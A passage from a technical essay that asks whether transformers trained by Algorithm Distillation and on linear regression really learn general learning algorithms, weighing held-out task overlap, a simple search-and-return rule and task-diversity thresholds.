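No agent can reach the goal by a shorter route, so 16.5 is also the best possible average. Even a network containing a powerful general learning algorithm could at best match the rule.

The wandering half of the rule is less efficient, but it barely lowers the score. Laskin and colleagues ran the dark rooms for 1,000 episodes, so an agent that wandered for 50 episodes without any reward would lose only 5 per cent of its total. A fixed search route does far better. The 80 squares around the centre divide into four blocks of 4 by 5, arranged like the blades of a pinwheel, and each block has a corner square next to the start. A zigzag through one block takes exactly 20 steps, so four episodes cover the whole room without visiting any square twice, and an agent that follows this route always finds the goal by the end of the fourth.

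The goal is harder to find in the 17 by 17 room, but returning to it is easier to get right because the agent is rewarded only once per episode. An agent that takes a detour and still arrives in time gets the same reward as one that walks straight there.

One reader replied to Marks that Watermaze looked like a more serious challenge. It is harder in that the agent has to work out its location from images, but the network can learn that skill in training because only the platform moves from task to task. Marks answered that the platform stays in the same place between episodes, so an agent can still succeed by returning to where it last found the platform. This is true even with infinitely many goal positions.

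The network learned faster than A3C, but its speed isn't evidence of a general algorithm either. A3C starts each task with no information that there is a single hidden goal or that the goal stays in the same place. An agent with that information needs to find the goal only once, so an agent following the narrow rule should succeed quickly.

Laskin and colleagues explain the speed differently. The 100 copies in A3C learn from one another's experience, so each copy improves in relatively few of its own steps, and the network imitates the record of a single copy. The researchers also got a faster learner by training on every tenth episode from a single copy. Both explanations could be true.

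Marks had not looked at the network's weights, but he wrote that he "strongly suspect[ed]" it had learned something like this rule. His argument shows that a very simple strategy could produce the published scores, which is enough to make them weak evidence for a general algorithm. Laskin and colleagues published attention maps that show the network drawing on steps from several earlier episodes, but any strategy that involves remembering the goal would do that.

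### How close the held-out goals are

Laskin and colleagues mention held-out test data but don't state how many Dark Room goals they held out. If they sampled training goals at random from all 81, 2,000 histories would average about 25 per goal, and the chance of missing even one goal would be roughly one in a billion. The test goals were therefore new only if the researchers deliberately excluded them from training.

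Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, do state their split for the same room, with 65 goals for training and 16 for testing. Suppose they chose the 16 at random, and consider a held-out goal that is not against a wall. It has four neighbouring squares. For none of them to be a training goal, all four must be among the other 15 held-out goals, and the probability of that is

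(15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 1 / 1,160.

Held-out goals against a wall have fewer neighbours, so they are more likely to have no training goal next to them. Even so, fewer than one random split in 15 would contain any held-out goal without a training goal next to it. It is also nearly certain that every row and column contains a training goal. The network receives its position as two coordinates, so a held-out goal is a new combination of a row and a column that each appeared in training goals, and it is almost always next to a square where agents collect rewards in the training data.

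Later papers mostly kept this kind of split. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a 10 by 10 room with 80 training goals and 20 held out, and *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses the same numbers. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) and *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hold out only about a tenth of the goals. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) includes much larger rooms but still has 80 training goals. The last column below gives the chance that a goal outside the training set and away from the walls has no training goal next to it.

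| Source | Room | Training goals | Other goals | No adjacent training goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | 9 × 9 | 73 | 8 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Zisman and colleagues | 9 × 9 | 65 | 16 | 1 in 1,160 |
| *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | 10 × 10 | 80 | 20 | 1 in 970 |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* | 20 × 20 | 80 | 320 | 41 in 100 |
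| *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* | 40 × 20 | 80 | 720 | 66 in 100 |

Success in the two largest rooms would show that a network can find a goal without having trained on an adjacent one. It would not be evidence against Marks's rule, which works the same way in all five rooms.

Networks do not learn the rule automatically, however. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) reports that none of the methods it compares could generalise in the 9 by 9 room after training on only 10 goals. A network apparently has to see goals across much of the room before it acts as if the goal could be anywhere.

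*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that held-out goals "may still be solvable by interpolation across nearby training tasks". It follows a design from *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which the goals and some added obstacles lie mostly near the centre in training and near the edge at test time. The 2026 paper describes the edge regions only as underrepresented in training, so its test goals may still lie within the training support.

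Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, separated training and test tasks more sharply. They placed goals towards the centre in training and towards the edge at test time, so the test tasks lie outside the training support. A network that succeeds on them has extended what it learned to a part of the room where it saw few rewards or none, which is harder than filling gaps between training goals. But it can still succeed by returning to where it found the reward while avoiding obstacles on the way.

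### Experts, demonstrations and the length of the window

Three further tests by Laskin and colleagues might seem to require more than a simple rule. One was expert distillation, in which they trained the same kind of network with the same long window, but only on the behaviour of agents that had finished learning. This network's scores stayed flat or got worse in the dark rooms and Watermaze. They attribute this to the training data, which showed experts heading straight for the goal and never exploring.

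Marks accepted that the expert network failed to explore, but he did not think this counted against his rule. Every episode in the expert data ends on the goal with a reward, so a network trained on that data can't learn to behave differently after an unsuccessful episode. He guessed that it picks some goal from its training and keeps walking there, whether or not it gets a reward. The learning histories contain both failures and successes, and a network needs both to learn to return after a reward and look elsewhere without one. Expert distillation should therefore fail whether Algorithm Distillation teaches a general algorithm or a narrow rule.

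Laskin and colleagues also tested the networks with partial demonstrations. They filled the context window with behaviour from agents at various stages of learning, from nearly random to nearly expert, and then ran each network from that point in Dark Room. The expert network improved slightly at first and then stayed at about the level of the demonstration. The Algorithm Distillation network improved until it was close to optimal, and did so sooner when the demonstration was better.

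The expert network's behaviour suggests a small change to Marks's guess. A network that simply picked a goal from training shouldn't benefit from a good demonstration. But in the expert data the previous episode always ended at the goal, so the network could have learned to go wherever that episode ended. An agent following this rule would do well after a good demonstration and badly after a poor one, much as the expert network did.

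Marks's rule could also explain the other network's steady improvement, which looks more like real learning. The rule should produce a sudden jump in each run, but averaging over many runs can hide the jumps. Suppose, for illustration, that each episode of wandering has a 20 per cent chance of finding the goal, and that the agent returns to it in every later episode. The share of runs that already know the goal is 20 per cent at the start of the second episode, 49 per cent at the start of the fourth and 89 per cent at the start of the eleventh. The average reward from returning rises smoothly from 3.3 to 8.1 to 14.7, even though no single agent improves gradually. The rule also correctly predicts faster improvement after a better demonstration, which is more likely to contain a reward already.

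Marks also allowed for some real gradual improvement. He thought the network would act less competently when its context window looked like the early part of a learning history. The loss encourages this because the best prediction for a beginner's next action is another beginner's action.

Laskin and colleagues first saw improvement when the window was about one episode long, and the network needed a window of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. Any strategy that carries information from one episode to the next needs a window that reaches back into the previous episode, so this result rules out very few strategies.

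The need for several episodes could be more informative, but that depends on whether the test used Dark Room or its key-and-door variant, and the paper names both. In Dark Room, an agent that found the goal in the previous episode was still standing on it when that episode ended. It needs at most eight steps to reach the goal in the next episode, so its last reward is always recent, and a window of about nine steps would be enough to follow the rule. A network that needed two to four episodes must have been using more of its history, perhaps to avoid squares it had already searched or to estimate how far the agent it was imitating had progressed. In the key-and-door variant, each reward comes only once in a 50-step episode, so even the simple rule requires a much longer window.

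### The bandit with shifted odds

The best evidence in the paper for a learned learning algorithm comes from a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. Laskin and colleagues recorded UCB, a rule that gives a bonus to arms that have been tried less, and trained the network to imitate it. The more rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95 per cent of the time in training and even-numbered 95 per cent of the time at test. The network did nearly as well as UCB under the new odds. RL² had learned the original bandits just as reliably but did not adapt to the change.

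An agent trained to maximise reward should exploit the bias towards odd arms by trying them first, because in training the odds that the reward is under an odd arm are 19 to 1 before the first pull. At test time the odds are 1 to 19, so the agent's initial estimate of the odds is wrong by a factor of 361, and it wastes many of its 100 pulls.

UCB makes no such assumption. It chooses arms based only on how often it has pulled each one and the rewards it received, so it treats odd and even arms alike. The correct prediction for a given history is therefore the same in training and at test time, and only the frequency of the histories changes. A network that has learned to imitate UCB accurately shouldn't acquire the bias. Its success is decent evidence that it learned something like UCB, which is clearly a learning algorithm.

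The test is still less demanding than the label "out of distribution" suggests, because the new odds only change how often cases appear that were already possible in training. About 50 of every 1,000 training bandits would have favoured the even arms. Success would have been much more impressive if the even arms had never been the rewarding ones in training. Even then, the network would have learned a rule for choosing among ten arms, which is little evidence that it could learn a different kind of task.

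### What later experiments suggest the networks learn

Zisman and colleagues asked whether the training data had to come from a learning algorithm. They wrote an agent that knew where the goal was and walked there, but they made it take some actions at random. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero, so the record looked like that of an agent improving with practice, although the agent learned nothing. A transformer trained on these fake histories still improved from episode to episode on the 16 held-out goals.

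This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network has to copy a reinforcement learning algorithm from its data, because these data contained none. It is consistent with task inference, since a network needs to work out where the goal is and how noisy the fake learner has become to predict the learner's next action.

In a second experiment, the noise never disappeared. The best behaviour in the data earned 6.36 per episode in Dark Room, 40 per cent of what an optimal agent would get, but the trained network reached 14.08. This improvement over its teacher could have a simpler explanation than real learning if the network favours the action it considers most likely. When the teacher acts at random half the time, it takes its intended action with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.1. The intended action is still by far the most likely at every step, so always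 choosing the most likely action removes the noise.

Kwon and colleagues went further and wrote a teacher that closely resembles Marks's rule. In Dark Room it searches until it gets its first reward, and from then on follows the shortest path it knows that avoids obstacles. It searches more cautiously as it uses up its allowance for collisions. They adopted this teacher partly because networks trained on the histories of a standard safe learning algorithm had adapted badly in some other environments. On the unseen tasks, which had goals towards the edge, networks earned more reward and collided less when the teacher's allowance had varied during training than when it had been fixed. This work shows that researchers can now put a search-and-return rule into the training data on purpose and still describe the result as in-context reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show what Laskin's network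 learned.

The most direct evidence comes from the internals of a related network, a small transformer that Fang and Rajan (2025) trained in *From Memories to Maps* on 5 by 5 grids with a hidden goal. The network received each square as a list of ten random numbers, and every test room used new lists, so it could not read off its coordinates as a network can in Dark Room. Its context window held a record of another agent exploring the room, and it had to choose the best action from a given square.

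The network performed almost as well as possible once the record contained a single reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, did much worse on the same records. In more than 60 per cent of test runs, the network also took shortcuts through squares it had never seen, compared with 2 per cent for an agent acting at random. Judging by behaviour alone, one might well conclude that the network was planning a route.

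Fang and Rajan then looked at how the network made its choices. They could read the agent's position and the angle to the goal from the network's second layer. Blocking the network's attention to its memories of squares near the agent or near the goal made its choices worse. Blocking its memories of the squares in between made no such difference, although a route planner would need them. They concluded that the network pieces together a map from the record, works out the direction of the goal and steps that way. They found no sign that it plans paths or learns values as standard algorithms do.

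The networks for tree-shaped mazes used a different shortcut. In a maze of 127 junctions, an agent heading for the reward has to choose a branch at only six, and everywhere else the right move is back towards the root. The network marked its memories of the path containing those six junctions and moved the agent towards the root whenever it was off that path. Each family of tasks had produced a shortcut that would be useless in the other.

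The grid result resembles the returning half of Marks's rule, though the network also does some map-making because the squares were disguised. This is evidence against search inside that network. But Fang and Rajan trained it on optimal actions rather than learning histories, and it never had to explore for itself, so the result can't establish what an Algorithm Distillation network does.

Marks also proposed a behavioural test of whether a network trained only on Dark Room could learn from its window to collect keys and unlock boxes. He would take success as strong evidence of a learned optimizer with a reasonably general reinforcement learning algorithm. By Hubinger's definition, success would be strong evidence of the general algorithm but only indirect evidence of internal search. The test could also be unfair, because a network that has only ever received two coordinates and a reward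 has no way to recognise a key.

A fairer version would test a Dark Room network on the key-and-door variant, which has the same grid and similar inputs. In that variant, the agent is rewarded at the door only after finding an invisible key. An agent that returns to the location of its last reward would go straight to the door and get nothing, whereas a general learner could learn to find the key first.

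A variant called Darkroom-Permuted instead changes what the actions do. It keeps the start and the goal in fixed opposite corners and shuffles the five actions, which gives 120 tasks. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* trains on 108 of them and tests on the other 12. An agent trained this way can learn a new narrow rule, which is to try the actions until it finds the two that lead away from its corner and then keep using them. Shuffling the actions for an agent trained only on the ordinary Dark Room would be much more revealing, because knowing the goal's location would no longer be enough to reach it.

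*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls Dark Room relatively simple and comes closer to the test Marks had in mind. It uses Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds with objects and doors, and reserves four types of task for testing. In one, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. But the training tasks already include picking up keys and opening doors, so an agent could succeed by combining familiar steps with a new destination.

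## Number of training tasks against difference between them: Key-to-Door and linear regression

Dark Room hides one goal in a 9 by 9 grid, so it has at most 81 tasks. Dark Key-to-Door uses the same grid but hides a key and a door. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it first reaches the key, and another when it then reaches the door. Each can be on any square, so there are 81² = 6,561 combinations, and Laskin and colleagues count every combination as a task. An episode lasts 50 steps and starts on a random square.

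Key-to-Door has enough tasks to test how many Algorithm Distillation needs before the network can handle tasks it did not train on. But adding tasks does not necessarily make them more different from one another, and Key-to-Door does not separate the number of tasks from the difference between them. Experiments on linear regression have varied the two independently.

### Unseen pairs of familiar squares

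Laskin and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of key-and-door pairs and ran each for 300 episodes on the same set of test pairs. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 pairs did not improve with experience on the test pairs. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 improved somewhat but did not perform well overall. Those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 pairs, about 18 and 37 per cent of the total, performed best.

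Laskin and colleagues describe their main result as "in-distribution generalization". Their network saw fewer than 2,000 pairs in training and then did almost as well as possible on test pairs that were mostly unseen. This description is more modest than the 18 per cent figure might suggest, since a network that trains on that share of the tasks and does well on the rest seems to have generalised a long way.

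An unseen pair need not contain anything new. Suppose training never put the key in the top left corner and the door in the centre at the same time. It may still have put the key in that corner with other doors, and the door in the centre with other keys. If the N training pairs are a uniform random sample, the chance that a given square never held the key is

(80/81)^N,

and the same goes for the door.

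| Training pairs | Share of all pairs | A given key square never appears | Both squares of a random test pair appear | Result on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1% | 89% | 1% | No improvement |
| 18 | 0.3% | 80% | 4% | No improvement |
| 37 | 0.6% | 63% | 14% | Some improvement |
| 75 | 1.1% | 39% | 37% | Some improvement |
| 151 | 2.3% | 15% | 72% | Some improvement |
| 1,212 | 18% | Under 1 in a million | Practically 100% | Among the best |
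| 2,424 | 37% | Under 1 in a million | Practically 100% | Among the best |

With 1,212 training pairs, then, a test pair is almost certainly a new combination of two familiar squares.

This fits the results but does not prove the cause. With 151 training pairs, 72 per cent of test pairs should consist of familiar squares, yet the network still did poorly. Perhaps it needs training on each square several times. The key appears on each square fewer than two times on average with 151 pairs, and about 15 times with 1,212. The extra pairs may also have helped because they came with extra data, since Laskin and colleagues do not report whether they kept the total amount of data the same.

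The small improvements in the middle rows are also hard to interpret, because even the network trained only on expert behaviour improved slightly in Key-to-Door, unlike in the other environments. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the random starts, which sometimes put the agent near the key.

A cleaner experiment would train two networks, each on a different set of 81 key-door pairs. The first set would match every key square with a different door square, so that all 81 squares appear in both roles. The second would contain every combination of nine key squares and nine door squares. If only the number of tasks matters, the two networks should do equally well on the remaining pairs.

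### One more square to remember

As with held-out squares in Dark Room, the near-optimal scores on unseen pairs rule out a memorised list. Training used fewer than 2,000 pairs, so each key square was paired with fewer than 25 of the 81 possible doors on average. In an unseen pair, the door is not one of those, so an agent that considered only its training pairs should often miss the second reward.

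The scores are consistent with a slightly longer version of Marks's rule for Dark Room, in which the agent searches for the key, then for the door, and in later episodes walks to the key and then to the door. Two random squares on this grid are 2 × 80/27 ≈ 5.9 steps apart on average, so the whole trip takes about 12 steps and never more than 32. The agent has 50 steps, so once it knows both squares it collects both rewards every time. Hiding a door as well as a key multiplied the number of tasks by 81, but the agent only has to remember one more square.

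### When familiar parts are enough

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied the general version of this situation. Each of their tasks consists of T steps with D options per step, which makes D^T tasks. They prove that a random sample of

D ln(100DT)

training tasks is enough for some learner to identify an unseen task with at least 98 per cent probability, given unlimited data on each training task and enough demonstrations of the new one.

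For D = 81 and T = 2, the formula gives about 785 tasks, or 12 per cent of the 6,561. The formula closely matches the calculation above. There are DT parts, and each is missing from N random tasks with a probability of at most e^(−N/D), so with 785 tasks the chance that any part is missing is at most about 1 per cent.

The figure of 785 falls between 151 pairs, where Laskin's network did poorly, and 1,212, where it did well. That is encouraging, but the theorem only establishes that a suitable learner exists, and training might not produce it. The theorem's learner also receives demonstrations of the new task, whereas an agent in Key-to-Door has to find the key and the door itself.

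Abedsoltan and colleagues gave a transformer strings of ten bits, each with an answer that depended on two secret positions. The answer was 1 if the bits in those positions differed and 0 if they matched. Each of the 45 possible pairs of positions was a separate task. On held-out pairs, the transformer did only slightly better than chance, however many pairs it had trained on. When the examples also included the first secret bit as an intermediate step, its accuracy on held-out pairs became almost perfect as the number of training pairs grew.

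Key-to-Door is more like the version with the intermediate step, because the reward at the key reveals half the solution before the agent starts looking for the door. An environment that gave no reward for the key would be a harder test of whether a network can combine familiar parts.

The choice of training tasks also matters. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that a network trained on nearly all of the tasks can still fail on the rest if someone picks the training tasks adversarially. In Key-to-Door, a designer could hold out the 81 pairs that have the key on one particular square. The network would then train on 6,480 pairs, nearly 99 per cent of the total, but none of them would have the key on the square used in testing.

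### Two formulas for the same problem

In a grid world, nobody can list every strategy that a network might have learned. Linear regression is easier to analyse because the main rival strategies are formulas. Each task is a hidden list of D weights, written w. An example consists of D random inputs x and an output

y = w · x + noise,

where w · x means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. The network sees several examples from one task and predicts the output for new inputs, with its own weights frozen. It takes no actions, so this is in-context learning but not reinforcement learning.

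Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used eight input variables, up to 16 examples and a noise variance σ² of 0.25. They drew M weight vectors from a normal distribution and trained a transformer on those tasks alone, with new inputs and noise each time. The test vectors came from the same normal distribution but lay outside the training support, which contains only the M original vectors.

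The strategy with the lowest possible training error estimates w as a weighted average of the memorised training vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Each training vector gets more weight the better it fits the examples. This is task inference over a list. Its rival is ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X and y collect the inputs and outputs seen so far and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression finds the weights that best fit the examples, with a slight pull towards zero, and does not use a list of earlier tasks. It is optimal when the task could be any vector from the normal distribution.

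Suppose there is one input, the training tasks have slopes of 1 and 2, and the true slope in a new task is 1.4. After ten examples with x = 1 and y = 1.4, the memorising estimator gives a slope of 1.02 and ridge regression gives 1.37. After 100 such examples, ridge regression gives 1.40, but the additional examples have moved the memorising estimate to 1.00, further from the true slope.

Testing on new tasks therefore distinguishes the two strategies, and researchers can calculate exactly how badly the narrow one should do on them. In Dark Room, by contrast, the narrow rule gets the best possible score on every held-out goal.

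### The threshold in the number of tasks

With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer behaved like the memorising estimator. It did as well as possible on the vectors it had trained on and poorly on new ones. As the number of training vectors grew further, it beat the memorising estimator on new vectors by a widening margin, until its predictions closely matched those of ridge regression.

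Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more data on the same list of vectors. When the list was shorter than a threshold somewhere between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) vectors, the extra data made the network rely on the list more. Above the threshold, the extra data made the network more like ridge regression, even though the memorising estimator would have had a lower training error. They conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain what the network does.

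They checked two less interesting explanations. The network might not have had time to memorise so many vectors, but when they trained a smaller network four times as long, its threshold stayed at about 2,900. The network might also have stored the vectors imprecisely. To test this, they built an estimator that replaces each memorised vector with a cloud of nearby ones and tuned the size of the cloud to suit new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

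The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ with eight inputs to 2¹⁶ with 32. Weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Enlarging the small network raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store a longer list.

*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a far simpler network, with a single layer of linear attention, needs only a small number of independent tasks to come close to the best ridge regression. Such a network probably has little room to store a list of training tasks. So whether a benchmark has "many" tasks depends partly on the network trained on it.

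Raventós and colleagues call the new vectors "fundamentally new tasks", which seems too strong, since one formula solves all of them. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not the best method, the network learned the optimal estimator for that distribution instead. Like the bandit players, it had learned a method suited to the family its tasks came from. This method is more fully a learning algorithm than Marks's rule, since it recovers eight continuous numbers from noisy data, but the family of tasks is still narrow.

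Raventós and colleagues changed the number of tasks but not their spread. In all these experiments they drew the training vectors from the same normal distribution, whether there were 64 or 32,768 of them.

### Tasks from part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much the training tasks differed from each other. Each task has ten weights that form a vector of length 1, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They drew the training tasks from a cap, meaning all the points within some angle of a fixed centre. An angle of 90 degrees covers half of the sphere, and 180 degrees covers all of it. They trained 12 transformers on caps of 15 to 180 degrees, with fresh tasks throughout training, and tested each on narrow bands all over the sphere.

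Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well on unseen tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did roughly equally well everywhere, even on the side of the sphere opposite the cap's centre. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees.

A cap of 120 out of 180 degrees contains nearly all the tasks, not just two thirds of them, because it reaches well past the equator, and in ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator. The table gives the share of all tasks in each cap. The last column gives the mean squared error of the best possible prediction before the network has seen any examples, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

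| Half-angle of cap | Share of all tasks | Error before any examples |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | Under 1 in a million | 0.06 |
| 45° | 0.7% | 0.42 |
| 90° | 50% | 0.93 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.999 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 1.00 |

A network at the threshold had therefore trained on a distribution covering 94 per cent of the task space, or over 99 per cent in the noisy case. This makes the result less dramatic, though the tasks left out are the ones least like those at the centre of the cap.

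However, the share of tasks cannot determine the threshold. Goddard and colleagues found it near 120 degrees in every dimension they tried, and in three dimensions a cap of that size covers only 75 per cent of the sphere. The number of layers in the network made no difference either, but the kind of problem did. The threshold was about 135 degrees for a classification task, and about 60 or 135 degrees for a nonlinear regression task, depending on how they sampled the parameters.

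Goddard and colleagues also varied the number and spread of training tasks together. They trained 480 networks, four for each combination of 12 caps and ten numbers of tasks from 4 to 2,048, and found three regimes. Networks trained on too few tasks did well only on those tasks. Networks trained on many tasks from a small cap also did well on new tasks inside it, but failed outside it. Networks trained on many tasks from a large cap did well everywhere. The study counted a normalised error below 0.01 as success, and a different cutoff would move the boundaries between the regimes.

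The effect of the tasks' spread depended on how many tasks there were. Networks trained on a few tasks scattered over a large cap did poorly even on new tasks inside the cap, probably because the training tasks were too far apart.

Some of these networks generalised after training on at most 2,048 tasks, far fewer than Raventós and colleagues' threshold of over 16,000. The two figures are compatible because Raventós and colleagues looked for the point where extra data starts to push a network towards ridge regression, while Goddard and colleagues looked for low error.

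Laskin's Key-to-Door experiment varied only the number of tasks. All the training and test pairs came from the same set of 6,561. The experiment could show a network going from solving only memorised pairs to solving new ones from that set, but not whether it could handle anything outside the set.

### Why training can favour a specialist

Goddard and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary least squares, the standard general method, which is ridge regression without the pull towards zero. On tasks from their own caps, networks trained on small caps beat least squares after only a few examples. With ten unknown weights and no noise, least squares has an average error of 1 − k/10 after k examples if it chooses the shortest vector that fits, so it needs all ten examples to get below 0.06. But if every task lies within 15 degrees of a known centre, a network can reach 0.06 with no examples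 by assuming that the task is the centre.

The training loss favours this because it averages the error over all 50 predictions in a sequence, including the early ones. Least squares has an average error of 0.11 because it makes mistakes until it has seen ten examples. On a 15-degree cap, always assuming the centre has an average error of 0.06, so a strategy that ignores every example would score better in training than a general learning algorithm. A network can do better still by combining the assumption with some learning, and the specialised networks did use their examples. But with long sequences, the network trained on the 15-degree cap was less accurate than least squares.

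A narrow task distribution can thus make a specialised strategy a better choice for the base optimizer than the general algorithm. The bandit network's lead over UCB came partly from such specialisation.

Knowing the cap helps less as the cap grows, lowering the initial error by 7 per cent at 90 degrees but by only about 0.1 per cent at 120. At 120 degrees, a network therefore loses almost nothing by treating all directions alike. This may partly explain the transition, but it cannot be the full explanation, because in three dimensions knowing a 120-degree cap still lowers the initial error by 6 per cent, and the threshold is in the same place.

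### Leaving the training support

An ideal Bayesian learner for a cap would fail outside it. Its estimate is a weighted average of vectors in the cap, so it can never equal a vector of length 1 outside the cap, however many examples it sees. With many examples, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest vector inside. For a 120-degree cap and a task 175 degrees from its centre, the remaining gap is 55 degrees and the squared error is

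2 − 2 cos 55° ≈ 0.85,

which is little better than always answering zero.

Transformers trained on caps above the threshold had low error outside the cap. Even those trained on smaller caps, down to about 45 degrees, did better there than the ideal Bayesian learner. The same thing happened in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, where the network solved new tasks only because it did not fully minimise its training error.

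These results differ from the bandit experiments, where trained networks almost exactly matched the Bayesian ideal. Transformers that succeed outside their training support do so because they fall short of that ideal in a helpful way. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training has a built-in preference for simpler solutions. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would produce the behaviour they saw. Until someone identifies the preference, it is hard to predict when a network will generalize beyond its training support.

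### Failures at right angles

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also tested transformers outside the training distribution, using vectors at right angles to all the training vectors. Goddard and colleagues report that the transformers failed on these vectors. Least squares treats every direction alike, so a network that fails in some directions is not running least squares, even if it matches the method's scores in others.

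Goddard and colleagues also discuss two earlier failures. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found that transformers did badly when the input distribution changed, and Yadlowsky and colleagues found the same when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, even after training on diverse tasks. Goddard and colleagues suggest that more varied inputs might have prevented the failure in Ahuja and Lopez-Paz. They tested this by drawing the inputs, rather than the tasks, from a cap, and saw a similar but noisier transition at about 105 degrees.

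A theoretical result from Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, helps explain some of these findings. (This is a different group from the Kwon and colleagues who worked on Dark Room.) Suppose the output depends only on the first input in half of the training tasks, and only on the second in the other half. In the test tasks it depends on both, a combination with zero probability in training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues prove that, for every such mixture, the error of the best one-layer linear attention network falls to the level of the noise when it has enough examples.

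Now suppose that the test tasks also depend on something that never mattered in training, such as a third input. If the test tasks lie at an angle θ to the space that the training tasks span, the error approaches

q sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the number of dimensions in that space. At 30 degrees, the network misses a quarter of the signal. At 90 degrees it misses all of it and does no better than always answering zero, which agrees with Hill and colleagues' result. Transformers of the GPT-2 type showed the same pattern in experiments.

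This is the regression counterpart of Key-to-Door, with familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations. Kwon and colleagues propose that in-context learning seems to work out of distribution because the test tasks are inside the span of the training tasks.

That cannot be the full explanation of Goddard and colleagues' results. Even a 15-degree cap contains ten linearly independent vectors, so every task on the sphere is a weighted sum of training tasks, yet the networks trained on that cap still failed outside it. The theorem assumes a simpler network than a transformer and unlimited examples, which would outweigh any bias toward the cap. In these problems, lying inside the span of the training tasks seems to be necessary for generalization but not sufficient. Kwon and colleagues call the failure outside the span "a fundamental limitation of ICL" (in-context learning), but experiments on linear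 functions can't support such a broad claim.

### Matching scores and learned optimizers

Several groups have proposed that transformers solve these regression problems by running gradient descent or a similar method internally, improving an estimate of w step by step. A network that did this would be close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an optimizer.

The evidence for this is mixed. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the transformers' error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent achieves. Goddard and colleagues found a milder shortfall. Least squares reaches zero error after ten noise-free examples, but their general-purpose networks never quite did. A network could still be carrying out a few imprecise steps of gradient descent. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares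 Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) concludes that it is unclear whether findings about simplified networks apply to standard transformers trained in the usual way.

Matching the scores of ridge regression does not show that a network searches, because the ridge formula computes the answer directly, without trying out candidates. Gradient descent, which does search, can reach practically the same answer, so the scores can't show which method a network uses.

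### From regression to agents

The distinction between the number of tasks and their spread applies to any set of tasks, and it explains how a benchmark with thousands of similar tasks can be a weaker test than one with a few dozen more varied tasks. The comparison with a memorising strategy also applies to other sets of tasks. In Key-to-Door, it distinguishes an agent that has memorised a list of pairs from one that follows a general rule by remembering two squares.

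The linear regression thresholds do not carry over to reinforcement learning. An angle measures how different two linear tasks are, but Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how to measure this for other problems. We have no such measure for Dark Room and Key-to-Door, for example. Designers can widen a task family artificially, for instance by passing an agent's observations through random projections, but it is just as hard to measure how much wider the family becomes.

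Regression also leaves out exploration. The examples arrive at random and cover every direction, so a network with a wrong assumption about the task receives evidence against it. An agent has to gather its own evidence, and if it has learned that goals are always near the centre, it may never walk to the edge and find a goal there. Narrow training might therefore do more harm in reinforcement learning than in regression, though neither Raventós and colleagues nor Goddard and colleagues tested agents that act.

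Network size and training method may also affect the two settings differently. For Key-to-Door, Laskin and colleagues hid a random 30 per cent of the network's input items during training to prevent overfitting, which may help for the same reason that weight decay lowered the threshold in regression. But larger networks did better in Key-to-Door, while in regression, enlarging a small network raised the number of tasks it needed. Kwon and colleagues add that training on tasks with shared parts can speed up learning, so a network that does badly after training on a few similar tasks may just need more training.

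Key-to-Door could test the effect of spread directly. The four leftmost columns of the grid have 36 squares, which gives 36² = 1,296 pairs of key and door. One network could train on 1,212 of those pairs and another on 1,212 pairs from the whole grid, with the same amount of data. Both would then be tested with keys and doors in the four rightmost columns. If the first network did much worse, the number of tasks could not be the reason.

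## Locomotion and randomised physics: tasks that differ in one parameter

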